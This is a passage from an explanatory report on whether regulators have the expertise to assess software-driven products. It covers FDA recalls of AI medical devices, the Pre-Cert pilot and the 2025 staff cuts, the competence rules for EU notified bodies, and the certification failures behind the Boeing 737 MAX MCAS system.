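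A later study gives weaker support for the link with validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The raw rates fit the earlier result:

| Clinical performance study in the public record | Devices | Recalled |
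|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Much of the difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other device features. Devices with missing information had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect or a large one. Ren and colleagues still treat this as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1. Whether a device included hardware mattered more. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices.

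Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study. One of those studies gave results by sex and two by age. Ren and colleagues took their sample from that paper. The two papers are not independent replications, because both drew on FDA's list and must share most of their devices.

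All the studies rely on public summaries, so their results don't establish how well FDA's reviewers understand the software. A reviewer may have seen subgroup results that the company never published. Where validation really was missing, the reviewer would have known. The 510(k) route does not require prospective testing on patients, so a reviewer could clear a device that lacked it while understanding the software perfectly well. Lee and colleagues therefore propose changing the rules, either by requiring prospective evaluation or by issuing clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data.

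Many of the recalls also had little to do with machine learning. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 85 of them (75.2%) to software. Examples include delays in starting the hardware and scans that the software lost or sent to multiple patients. The pump laboratory's methods might find conventional faults like these.

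Faults peculiar to AI are probably the most likely to be missing from recall counts. A nurse may notice when a pump delivers ten times the intended dose. But if a program that should find 90% of tumours finds only 80% at one hospital, each missed tumour looks like an ordinary error, and someone has to compare hundreds of cases to discover the pattern. A low recall rate is therefore weak evidence that the models work as well as their manufacturers told FDA.

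### The attempt to assess developers instead of products

FDA doubted that a law written in 1976 suited software companies, which may update a product every few weeks. In July 2017 it started a pilot of a different approach, called Software Precertification. FDA would assess a company's culture and working methods, shorten or skip the review of some products from companies that did well, and monitor how the products performed on the market. Nine companies took part. FDA describes the results in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

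FDA staff interviewed the companies' engineers, clinical specialists and managers, and looked at the measures each company used to run its business. They identified 250 measures and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security, and rollbacks, in which a company withdraws an update and restores the previous version. FDA found that it learned more from monitoring these measures than from reading a company's written procedures. This makes sense, because the measures record what happened rather than what the company intended to do.

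The agency then tested whether an appraisal could replace part of a normal submission. Reviewers repeated earlier FDA product reviews, using appraisal summaries in place of some software documents. Brief summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. The early appraisals also had no preset criteria, and FDA concluded that their results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions.

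FDA gave several legal reasons for stopping:

- It could not require participants to supply any information that existing law did not already require.
- It had limited the pilot to nine companies, because collecting identical information from ten or more requires approval from the White House budget office.
- It could formally apply the new approach only through De Novo classification, a route for new types of low- or moderate-risk device, and few of the participants' products qualified.
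- A De Novo decision sets rules for every later device of the same type. Rules designed for an appraised company would also have applied to competitors that FDA had never appraised.

In September 2022 the FDA concluded that its Pre-Cert approach was not practical under current law and that a new system would need legislation. At least one expert, who had warned early on that the agency lacked the necessary authority, felt vindicated, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

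New legislation would not have solved the whole problem. FDA found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that it could not yet identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A well-run company can still train a model on unrepresentative scans. FDA had learned a similar lesson from infusion pumps. The pilot also assumed that good processes lead to safe software. Testing this would have required comparing product defects at companies with good and bad appraisals, and nine volunteer companies with few eligible products could not have provided a useful comparison.

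### The staff cuts of 2025

The pilot left product review in place, so FDA still needed people who could do it. In February 2025 the Trump administration fired more than 1,000 FDA employees over a holiday weekend, according to Reuters figures that BioPharma Dive repeated. HHS did not say how many worked in the device centre. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff*, Whitaker estimated that the centre lost at least 180 of its about 2,000 staff, and he had also heard figures of 230 to 240.

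The firings fell heavily on recent hires, and therefore on staff who worked on AI. Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center* reported that those dismissed included AI researchers and staff with doctorates who helped to evaluate imaging devices. Many employees received nearly identical letters criticising their performance, though several said their managers had told them that performance was not an issue. Industry fees had paid at least part of many of the salaries, so taxpayers saved less than the total pay of those dismissed.

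Within days, FDA began to reverse some of the cuts. Reuters reported plans to rehire around 300 people across the agency, and digital health staff were among those reinstated. Steve Silverman, a former device official who now runs a consulting firm, told Fortune that the mass dismissals had been "counterproductive" and welcomed the reversal. RAPS reported that Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, defended the dismissals as legal, arguing that the government could dismiss employees regardless of how their pay was funded.

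A second round of firings followed in April. MedTech Dive reports that staff in the device centre learned of their dismissal when their badges stopped working, and that some notices gave the wrong office or incorrect performance scores. HHS had announced in March that its reorganisation would save money and make the department more responsive and efficient. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. later admitted that some of the April firings were a mistake.

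GAO examined the staff who oversee device recalls, a different group from the reviewers who assess new products. FDA officials told GAO that they often lacked the people to read manufacturers' progress reports on recalls or to check in person that hospitals had acted on the recalls. FDA aims to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing its work, but it missed this target for 74% of the recalls it closed in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. These delays began well before the cuts. FDA was hiring three more recall staff and had contracted for a fourth person, but the federal hiring freeze of early 2025 left the three posts empty, and officials said the contract was cancelled.

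GAO also found that FDA no longer knew how many people it needed. The agency had completed a workforce plan for 2023 to 2027, with separate plans for the device centre and the inspection office, but by early 2025 officials considered all of these plans obsolete and had not replaced them. GAO recommended new workforce planning for recalls, and HHS agreed. Staffing matters for AI devices because much of the case for lighter review before sale, including change control plans, depends on someone noticing problems afterwards.

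By late 2026 the main proposal for rebuilding was the next agreement on industry fees, which would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032. FDA announced a draft on 7 July and held a public meeting on 5 August, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). RAPS reports that FDA presents the agreement as helping AI and digital health products and as part of a wider effort to remove barriers that delay patients' access to devices. *NHC Comments on MDUFA VI Commitment Letter* (2026), from the National Health Council, a coalition of patient organisations, describes the commitments on AI and reviewer training as meaningful.

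The draft would require the device centre to publish the number of employees in each office twice a year and its total hires once a year, but it sets no specific hiring goals, according to MedTech Dive. Staff numbers by office would show whether the centre had replaced the people it lost, but not how many of its reviewers can assess a machine-learning model. FDA does not appear to have published that number before the cuts or since.

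## Notified bodies for medical devices in the European Union

In the European Union, a manufacturer of anything riskier than a simple class I device usually needs a certificate from a notified body, which is typically a private company rather than a government agency like the FDA. Under the directives that applied until May 2021, the manufacturer chose the body and paid it. A certificate from any notified body was valid throughout the EU, so a manufacturer could apply wherever it expected the easiest review.

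Each member state designated and supervised the notified bodies on its own territory, and the quality of supervision varied. According to the recitals of a 2013 EU regulation, reproduced by Lexploria, designating authorities might not have the product knowledge to judge whether a notified body had done its work properly, and might not know about failings that other officials had found when checking products.

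The *Code of Conduct for Notified Bodies* (2015), from the bodies' own European association, Team-NB, covered staff qualifications and set minimum times for assessments. A minimum time is useful when bodies compete on price, because the easiest way to undercut a rival is to spend fewer days on the audit.

### The PIP implants and the fictitious hip

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Its notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland. According to the European Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had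 the implants. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, unless they had evidence that a device might break the rules.

In 2012 the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a manufacturer and took its fictitious hip implant to notified bodies. The design resembled a metal-on-metal hip that its maker had recalled because too many failed. A Slovak body was willing to approve it.

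Neither case concerned software. PIP deceived its auditors, and software expertise would not have helped them. The hip case is more relevant to assessors' competence, because a knowledgeable reader could have found the danger in the file.

### Joint assessments

From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined national authorities in examining notified bodies. These joint assessments made it harder for a lenient authority to protect a weak body. The number of bodies designated under the old directives fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2018. Some of the bodies that left had merged or withdrawn voluntarily, and some that remained could assess fewer types of device. There appears to be no official count of how many bodies lost their designation or had it narrowed because of the joint teams' findings.

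All notified bodies then had to apply again under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 or the accompanying regulation on diagnostic tests. There were 39 bodies in March 2023 and 53 by the end of 2025, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys all of them for the Commission.

The teams' findings on staff competence are mostly known secondhand. *Questions and answers* (2025), from the Medical Device Coordination Group, covers issues that came up in joint assessments. The group consists of national representatives, and the Commission chairs it. The answers suggest that the teams often had to settle what counts as relevant experience and when a person's past work creates a conflict of interest. The document does not report how many bodies fell short, or whether any reviewer had misjudged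 a product.

### What reviewers must know

Annex VII of the Regulation, *Requirements to be met by notified bodies* (European Parliament and Council, 2017), contains the competence rules. A notified body must write specific qualification criteria for at least nine areas of assessment, including software. It decides what the criteria are, and the authorities examine them when they assess the body.

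A product reviewer, who examines a device's technical file, needs a relevant degree or an equivalent qualification and four years' experience with healthcare products or in related work. The reviewer must have spent two of those years designing, making, testing or using the device or technology being assessed, or working on the scientific issues under assessment. These requirements are much more specific than the general accreditation standards, which let the employer decide how much experience is needed.

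The rules are less specific about software. NBOG's *Guidance on the Information Required for Conformity assessment bodies’ Personnel* (2017), which MDCG endorsed, gives eleven examples of suitable degree subjects, including toxicology and veterinary medicine but not computer science. A computer scientist can still qualify, since these are only examples, but the list reflects the kinds of products that notified bodies originally assessed.

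Reviewers can also gain their experience inside a notified body. According to guidance reported by RAPS, five full file assessments in the relevant area, over at least two years, can count as work experience. This is a practical way to train people when specialists are scarce, but the requirement doesn't include any measure of the faults a person found in those files.

The rules on keeping staff up to date have the same weakness. Annex VII requires notified bodies to monitor their staff's competence and performance. In its regular review, a notified body must at least confirm that each person knows the current law, standards and guidance and takes part in training, but it need not test whether the person can find a fault.

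The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) says notified bodies should usually hire people who have worked in industry, but those people cannot assess a former employer for three years and can never assess a device they helped to design. A body that hires a machine-learning engineer from a maker of imaging software therefore cannot have them assess the products they know best. These restrictions are probably a reasonable way to protect independence, though they are harder on a small body with only one such engineer.

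Notified bodies may not link pay to the results of assessments. MDCG warns that even bonuses for general objectives can be a problem if they are linked to the average result, and it expects joint assessment teams to check a sample of employment contracts. These rules protect individual reviewers from pressure more than they protect the company, which still needs clients.

### The software codes

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/2185* (2017) lists codes for types of device and technology. Authorities use the codes to define what a notified body may assess, and notified bodies use them to record what each employee may assess. Corinne Delorme of LNE, a French testing and certification organisation, said in a comment on the draft regulation that the codes are also a basis for demonstrating competence, particularly in joint assessments (quoted in RAPS, 2017).

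MDCG's *Explanatory note on MDR codes* (2019) describes how the codes work. Stand-alone software, which is not part of a physical device, gets the code MDA 0315. An infusion pump gets a code for devices that deliver substances to the body and, because software controls it, also gets MDS 1009. The team reviewing the pump should therefore include someone authorised for software and someone who understands pumps.

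The codes used to designate notified bodies are too broad to reveal much about their expertise in AI. MDA 0315 covers both a conventional program for planning radiotherapy and a neural network for detecting tumours, and there is no separate code for machine learning. An authority can attach conditions to a code, as in MDCG's example of a body that may assess implanted stimulators but not brain stimulators. It could exclude machine learning in the same way, but someone who sees only the code cannot tell whether the body has any machine-learning expertise.

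Site auditors, who examine the manufacturer's quality system, have a different set of codes for production technologies. These include metal processing, clean rooms, electronic components and packaging, but not writing software. NBOG says auditors' authorisation should always be based on these codes. An auditor could therefore be fully authorised to audit an AI company without ever having worked on software. MDCG's remedy is to add a qualified product reviewer to the audit team when product questions arise that the auditors lack the expertise to answer.

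The final reviewer and the person who decides on the certificate must be employees of the notified body. NBOG expects them to have broader but less specific knowledge than the product reviewer, and says that a final reviewer could be authorised for active devices in general. Active devices are those that depend on a source of energy, and under the Regulation they include software. Separating the roles makes it harder for a reviewer to approve a favoured client's device without proper scrutiny, and the final reviewer may notice a missing report. But if the product reviewer has misunderstood a neural network, the people who check the review are likely to know even less about the network.

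### One AI device from application to surveillance

Suppose a company applies for a certificate for a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans, and the program falls into class IIb, the second-highest risk class.

| Stage | Who does the work | Where software skill matters |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Project leader | Recognising that the device needs a machine-learning specialist |
| Technical file review | Product reviewer, with a clinical expert | Judging the training data, the tests and the software's design |
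| Quality-system audit | Site auditor, sometimes with a product reviewer | Tracing how the company labelled data, trained the model and controlled versions |
| Final review and decision | Employees with broader knowledge | Noticing a weak argument that the product reviewer accepted |
| Surveillance | Auditors and product reviewers | Judging updates and spotting a decline in performance |

Before the company applies, it and the notified body may discuss which requirements apply. The body is not allowed to advise the company on how to meet them, because it would later be assessing its own advice.

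The product reviewer then faces much the same questions as a reviewer at the FDA, such as whether the test scans came from different hospitals than the training scans. If the evidence is insufficient, the body must carry out further tests or ask the manufacturer to do so. The Regulation does not generally require the body to run the program on its own scans. For class IIa and IIb devices, the body reads only a representative sample of a manufacturer's files, so if a company has many products, its certificate may cover some whose files nobody outside the company has read.

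The association of German notified bodies developed a shared questionnaire for assessing AI devices, and Team-NB adopted a version in 2024. It covers the program's intended purpose, the data, the development of the model and the manufacturer's plans for monitoring it. Under the questionnaire, a model that continues to learn during use is generally unsuitable for certification unless the manufacturer can keep the changes within limits it has already validated. Common questions should make reviews more consistent, but reviewers still need the knowledge to judge the answers, and a reviewer without it could easily treat the questionnaire as a checklist.

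The audit gives the European system an advantage over the 510(k) route, because the FDA generally does not assess the quality system before clearance. A product reviewer with only the file may have to trust that the company did not test many versions on the same scans and submit the best result. An auditor at the company's offices can ask for records showing who opened the test data, when, and how many versions the company tried. But an auditor who doesn't know that repeated testing on the same data is a problem will probably check only that the company has a procedure for test data.

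After certification, the notified body conducts regular surveillance audits and reviews significant changes. Someone has to decide whether retraining the tumour program on new scans is a minor update or a change that needs approval. The reviewer has to understand how retraining can make the program worse for some patients even while improving its average score.

### How many assessors there are

At the end of 2025, the 53 notified bodies had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time staff working on conformity assessment, including those who assess diagnostic tests. External contractors made up 1,132 of these, or 23%. The Austrian National Public Health Institute also reports 854 staff with relevant clinical expertise.

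The survey gives no figure for software or AI specialists, and no other public count appears to exist. It reports which codes the certificates cover, but this measures the work the bodies have taken on, not how many people are qualified to do it. The clinical figure suggests that the missing number would not be difficult to collect. Bodies must already keep an up-to-date table of what each assessor may do, so they could count the people authorised for MDA 0315 within a day or so. Counting those with machine-learning experience would take longer, because someone would first have to define what counts as experience.

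One notified body, Scarlet in the Netherlands, certifies only software, including AI. Scarlet shows that a notified body can build a business on software expertise without income from certifying implants and syringes. A specialist is likely to attract better engineers and give them more practice. But all its income comes from software companies, and manufacturers that prefer a less expert reviewer can choose another notified body.

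The survey's figures on refusals are a poor measure of how strict the bodies are. By the end of 2025 the bodies had refused 944 of 31,101 applications under the Medical Device Regulation, about 3%. A body can refuse an application because it is incomplete or outside the body's competence, and a manufacturer whose product has serious faults may fix them or withdraw. The bodies also count refusals differently, and changes in method reduced the cumulative total from 1,157 to 918 between two surveys in 2025. By February 2026 the bodies had issued about 18,000 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, but nobody has published how many serious faults they found in their assessments.

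### The proposal to revise the Regulation

Manufacturers complained that certification had become slow, expensive and unpredictable. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that December, would reduce the notified bodies' work in several ways:

- For class IIa and IIb devices, a body would read the file of one representative device for a group, a category or a manufacturer's entire portfolio. It would no longer sample more files systematically during surveillance.
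- Surveillance audits could take place every two years where there were no safety issues, and bodies could replace visits with remote audits. Unannounced audits would require a specific reason.
- Certificates would no longer expire after five years at most. Bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead.
- Some software would move to a lower risk class.
- Where appropriate, a manufacturer and its notified body would agree on a predetermined change control plan, similar to FDA's.

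The proposal would also move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's list where most of the Act does not directly apply. The Commission estimates that its simplifications would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment, arguing that the targeted measures had no viable alternatives.

Reading one file per group makes sense for bone screws that differ only in length, but less sense for AI. A company might use the same software framework for programs that look for lung tumours, strokes and broken ribs. But each model learned from different scans and can fail in its own way, so a good file for the lung program is weak evidence about the stroke program.

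Sampling could fall sharply even for similar products. Team-NB's *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026), the notified bodies' reply to the proposal, says notified bodies now sample 5 to 15% of each group of medium-risk devices during surveillance, and that groups often contain more than 100 devices. Suppose 10 devices in a group of 100 have seriously flawed files. A random sample of ten files would include at least one flawed file 67% of the time, and a single random file would be flawed 10% of the time, though the reviewer would still have to notice the flaw.

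In its reply, which it adopted in April 2026 with contributions from about 50 experts, Team-NB also argues that the changes would make assessors less competent. Under NBOG's guidance, assessors have to carry out enough assessments under each code to keep their authorisation. With fewer files to read, some would fall out of practice, and bodies might have to give up specialised codes.

The argument is plausible, since people generally get worse at difficult tasks they rarely do. But Team-NB gives no figures on how much practice a reviewer needs, and its members would lose fees if the proposal passed. Team-NB suggests broadening or combining some codes so that bodies depend less on narrowly qualified people. This would make it easier for assessors to stay authorised, but the codes would show even less about what each person knows.

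Team-NB is more convincing when it describes particular products. The proposal would relax some requirements for "well-established" technologies, a category meant for simple and familiar devices. One manufacturer had already claimed this status for a smartphone app that processes and displays ultrasound images, because the app had been on the American market for 18 months. Team-NB wants to exclude all active devices, including software, from the category.

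The Commission would partly offset the lighter product review with closer supervision of notified bodies. Joint assessment teams would take part in monitoring each body at least every two years, and the full reassessment every five years would end. Team-NB welcomes the end of the five-year reassessment but objects to the two-year cycle. It says disagreements over how to correct problems found in earlier assessments often last more than two years, so a new assessment could begin before the last one had finished. It would prefer that joint assessments either take place only when there is a specific reason or replace most national surveillance.

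More frequent visits would help much more if the teams examined reviewers' judgements on real files than if they mainly rechecked procedures. To do this, the teams would need their own software experts. Otherwise, like earlier supervisors, they would be unable to tell whether a body had done its work properly.

Separate rules on notified bodies, published in May 2026, are mainly about speed and cost. According to *Annex VII* (2026), a timeline from BSI, which also runs a notified body, the rules on quotations and timelines apply from February 2027 and those on monitoring duration and costs from May 2027. The bodies' first annual reports on performance indicators are due in April 2028. These would be a good place to publish the number of software reviewers and the serious faults they had found.

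### The dispute over competence in AI

Notified bodies say they already assess AI competently. They have certified AI devices for years, and Team-NB says their staff's expertise is validated because national authorities have assessed it. Clinicians complain that results differ between bodies and that they cannot see what expertise a body has.

There is good evidence that notified bodies are inconsistent, though this evidence is not specifically about AI. The Commission's evaluation of the Regulation found that national authorities and notified bodies did not apply the rules consistently enough. Team-NB itself says that the definition of a device group, which affects how many files a body reads, can be interpreted in widely differing ways. The EU's expert panels have also often disagreed with notified bodies about high-risk devices.

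The clinicians are also right that the expertise is hard to see. A hospital can look up whether a body's designation includes MDA 0315, but the designation doesn't show how many machine-learning specialists the body employs or whether one of them reviewed the product the hospital wants to buy. This doesn't prove that the reviews are poor, because a body may have excellent reviewers whom outsiders know nothing about.

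A proficiency test, in which several notified bodies review the same technical file for an AI device, with known faults in the file, would provide much better evidence than either side has offered. If most of the bodies found the faults, they would have a strong answer to their critics. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI devices, and the nearest precedent is still the fictitious hip implant that journalists submitted to notified bodies.

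## The Boeing 737 MAX and the US Federal Aviation Administration

European notified bodies are separate companies from the manufacturers they assess, but in American aviation many assessors work for the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that an airliner's design meets its safety regulations before airlines can fly it, but the law lets the agency delegate much of the checking to qualified private people. At Boeing it did this through Organization Designation Authorization, under which Boeing employees examined the company's designs and tests and made decisions on the FAA's behalf.

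The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft later crashed: Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two flights died. On both flights, a sensor gave false readings, and flight-control software responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

### The office that oversaw Boeing

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which an international team wrote for the FAA after the crashes, describes how delegation worked. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes, and some of them were new engineers with little experience of judging whether aircraft are safe to fly.

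The office audited the delegated engineers and made the decisions the FAA had kept for itself. Certification plans set out how a manufacturer will show that it meets the regulations. The FAA initially let Boeing's organisation accept about 40% of the MAX's plans, and it handed over more as the project went on. The FAA kept the safety documents related to the new flight-control software at first, but later delegated those too.

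Most aviation authorities delegate certification work because it gives them expertise they lack. But an agency that delegates still has to decide which parts of a design to review itself. Its engineers need to know enough to recognise a dangerous feature, and someone has to tell them that the feature exists.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines and placed them differently, which changed its handling at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In tight turns at high speed, the MAX risked failing the FAA's handling requirements.

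Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and change how heavy the control column felt. In simplified form, it worked like this:

1. A vane on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.
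2. If the flaps were up and the reading was too high, the software moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could move the stabilizer back with electric switches on the control column.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they stopped, MCAS activated again.

When the vane works, its reading falls as the nose comes down and MCAS stops, but a broken vane can keep reporting a high angle even in a dive. The left vane on the Ethiopian flight showed 74.5 degrees after takeoff, far beyond any angle at which an airliner can fly normally.

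According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS activated four times on that flight and more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, the day before. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and the plane landed safely. The captain's maintenance entries did not mention this step, so the next crew did not know about it.

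### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at low speed too and move the stabilizer further. The tail has less effect at low speed, so the stabilizer must move further to push the nose down.

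The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced this change through successive versions of the software's requirements:

| Version | What it covered | Safety analysis of MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High speed only | Boeing analysed failures |
| Revision D | Low speed added during flight tests | The team found none |
| Revision E | The version on the certified aircraft | The team found none |

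Boeing did not repeat the analysis when it added low speeds, because it considered high speed the critical case. Its engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated false activations, but they judged these no worse than a single one because they assumed that the pilot would fully undo each movement before the next.

A separate Boeing analysis of vane failures considered only the worst combination, in which one vane gave no reading and the other gave a false one. Boeing had classified this combination as catastrophic before it added MCAS, so it did not update the analysis afterwards. A false reading from one vane alone is much more likely than this double failure, and MCAS had made it far more dangerous.

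Little of this reached the FAA's specialists. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. They warned in their meeting notes that emphasising a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A delegated engineer agreed with the plan, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that this engineer told the FAA. Hours after the managers approved the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. Committee staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with its request to the FAA.

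Boeing spread its description of MCAS over several of the documents it submitted to the FAA, many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737. The certification plans never mentioned that MCAS had been expanded to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, while Boeing kept important assumptions in internal documents. Some FAA staff had also attended briefings on MCAS, but the international team could not see what Boeing told them, so a few people at the agency may have known more than the documents show.

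### Why software checks could not reveal the hazard

Developers of airliner software generally follow the standard DO-178C or its predecessor, DO-178B, which applied to the MAX's flight control computer. The standard is strictest for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers break the system requirements into detailed software requirements, write code to meet them, and test the code against them. They keep records linking each requirement to the code and tests, and auditors check these records in stages.

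This is a good way to find faults in code, such as the Therac-25's skipped turntable check, where a program fails to do what its designers asked. But if the requirements are faulty, a program can do exactly what its designers asked and still be dangerous.

An engineer could test MCAS by entering a high angle of attack and checking that the software moves the stabilizer to push the nose down. This test would not have revealed the problem on the Ethiopian flight, where MCAS pushed the nose down as designed in response to a falsely high reading from the vane. Reading the code more carefully would not have helped much either, because the code correctly implemented the decision to rely on one vane.

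Before the software team starts work, system engineers choose how many sensors to use, how far the stabilizer may move, and what the pilots will do if something fails. A different industry guideline, ARP4754A, covers this stage. Boeing had chosen to follow it, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found many instances in which the company's process did not meet the guideline's objectives. For example, Boeing recorded assumptions separately from the requirements and had no obvious way to ensure they stayed valid when the design changed.

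The most important assumption was about how quickly pilots would react. FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. In those four seconds MCAS could move the stabilizer by a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. The team found no studies that supported these times. It traced the three-second figure to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and it cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected something to go wrong. The reactions of a test pilot who is waiting for one particular failure don't reliably predict how a crew will respond to several alarms at once.

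Boeing had its own evidence that four seconds was too short. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". At least four delegated engineers knew about this. Committee staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though they acknowledge that Boeing was not required to share it.

Boeing classified a false activation as "hazardous", which meant its probability could be no more than 1 in 10 million. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, because the aircraft would seldom be in the relevant flight conditions. The failure itself could then have a probability as high as 1 in 10,000. The team said that this was not standard practice, and that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

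Boeing's design guidelines required that MCAS not interfere objectionably with the pilot's control of the aircraft or with recovery from a dive, but it interfered with both. The guidelines did not specify what should happen when a vane failed, so somebody had to think of that case before anyone could test it.

The repair of MCAS also shows what a software review can miss. The FAA asked a group of specialists, the Technical Advisory Board, to examine Boeing's new design, and they reported in *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). In May 2019 the board found nothing wrong with the software development process and had high confidence that the program met its requirements. But the review assumed the requirements were complete, and more detailed safety analysis then led Boeing to change them. The software was probably already among the most closely examined in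 aviation when FAA staff simulated two very unlikely hardware failures in a flight control computer and found that the stabilizer again pushed the nose down unacceptably. Boeing reclassified these failures as catastrophic and made the aircraft's two flight control computers monitor each other.

### What the international team concluded

Christopher Hart, a former head of the US National Transportation Safety Board, chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Its 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA, and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. The team met for four weeks in total between May and September 2019. It heard from FAA and Boeing staff and spent two weeks reading the compliance documents that Boeing held, though export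 controls and the rules on accident investigations restricted what it could see.

The team concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in certifying it, to assess Boeing's work independently. The team believed that if the agency's technical staff had understood the details, they would probably have required a formal paper on this new use of the stabilizer. Writing it would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose. This judgement about what would have happened is plausible, because the danger is not hard to see once someone sets out what MCAS can do with a false reading.

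The FAA's rules for modified aircraft also made the danger easier to miss. They require an assessment of each change and of the areas it affects. MCAS was a change, but the vanes were the same as on the previous 737. Because MCAS did not affect the vanes, the rules did not require anyone to examine how the vanes affected MCAS. The team wanted the FAA to assess every change at the level of the whole aircraft, including its crew.

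The shortage of specialists was worst in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. The FAA had very few human factors experts working on certification, and nobody designed a human factors test for MCAS. A software engineer could have understood all of the MCAS code without knowing how a frightened crew would respond to the system. The team also suspected that the 24 engineers in the Boeing office were too few for their workload, and it could not determine how experienced most of them were.

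The team found signs of undue pressure on the delegated engineers, and the FAA's office had already made a finding about this after interviewing them. Engineers with a concern first had to try to resolve it inside Boeing's organisation. Boeing let them contact the FAA directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and they then had to summarise the conversation for their own organisation.

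Hart wrote in his covering letter that regulations cannot anticipate every way in which complex systems may interact, so an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe. Some of the Boeing engineers the team met described their work as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily appreciating the safety reasons behind them. This is a form of checklist assessment, and it can happen even when the engineers are excellent.

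The letter also said that the recommendations did not address whether delegation was desirable in general. The team thought that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved. Its findings are therefore better evidence for a stronger FAA office than for ending delegation.

### What the delegated engineers knew

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. They were much harsher than the international team, accusing the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight". Their evidence suggests that the delegated engineers did not lack technical knowledge. In 2015, one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In 2016, one raised concerns about repeated activations and the effect of false sensor readings.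 These were the central problems in both crashes, the first of which happened at least two years later. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the engineer did not pass them to the FAA.

This supports one of the main arguments for delegation, that people inside the company are better placed to notice a fault. But the FAA benefits from their knowledge only if they share it. In Boeing's November 2016 survey of its delegated engineers, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Committee staff noted that not every failure to inform the FAA broke the agency's rules.

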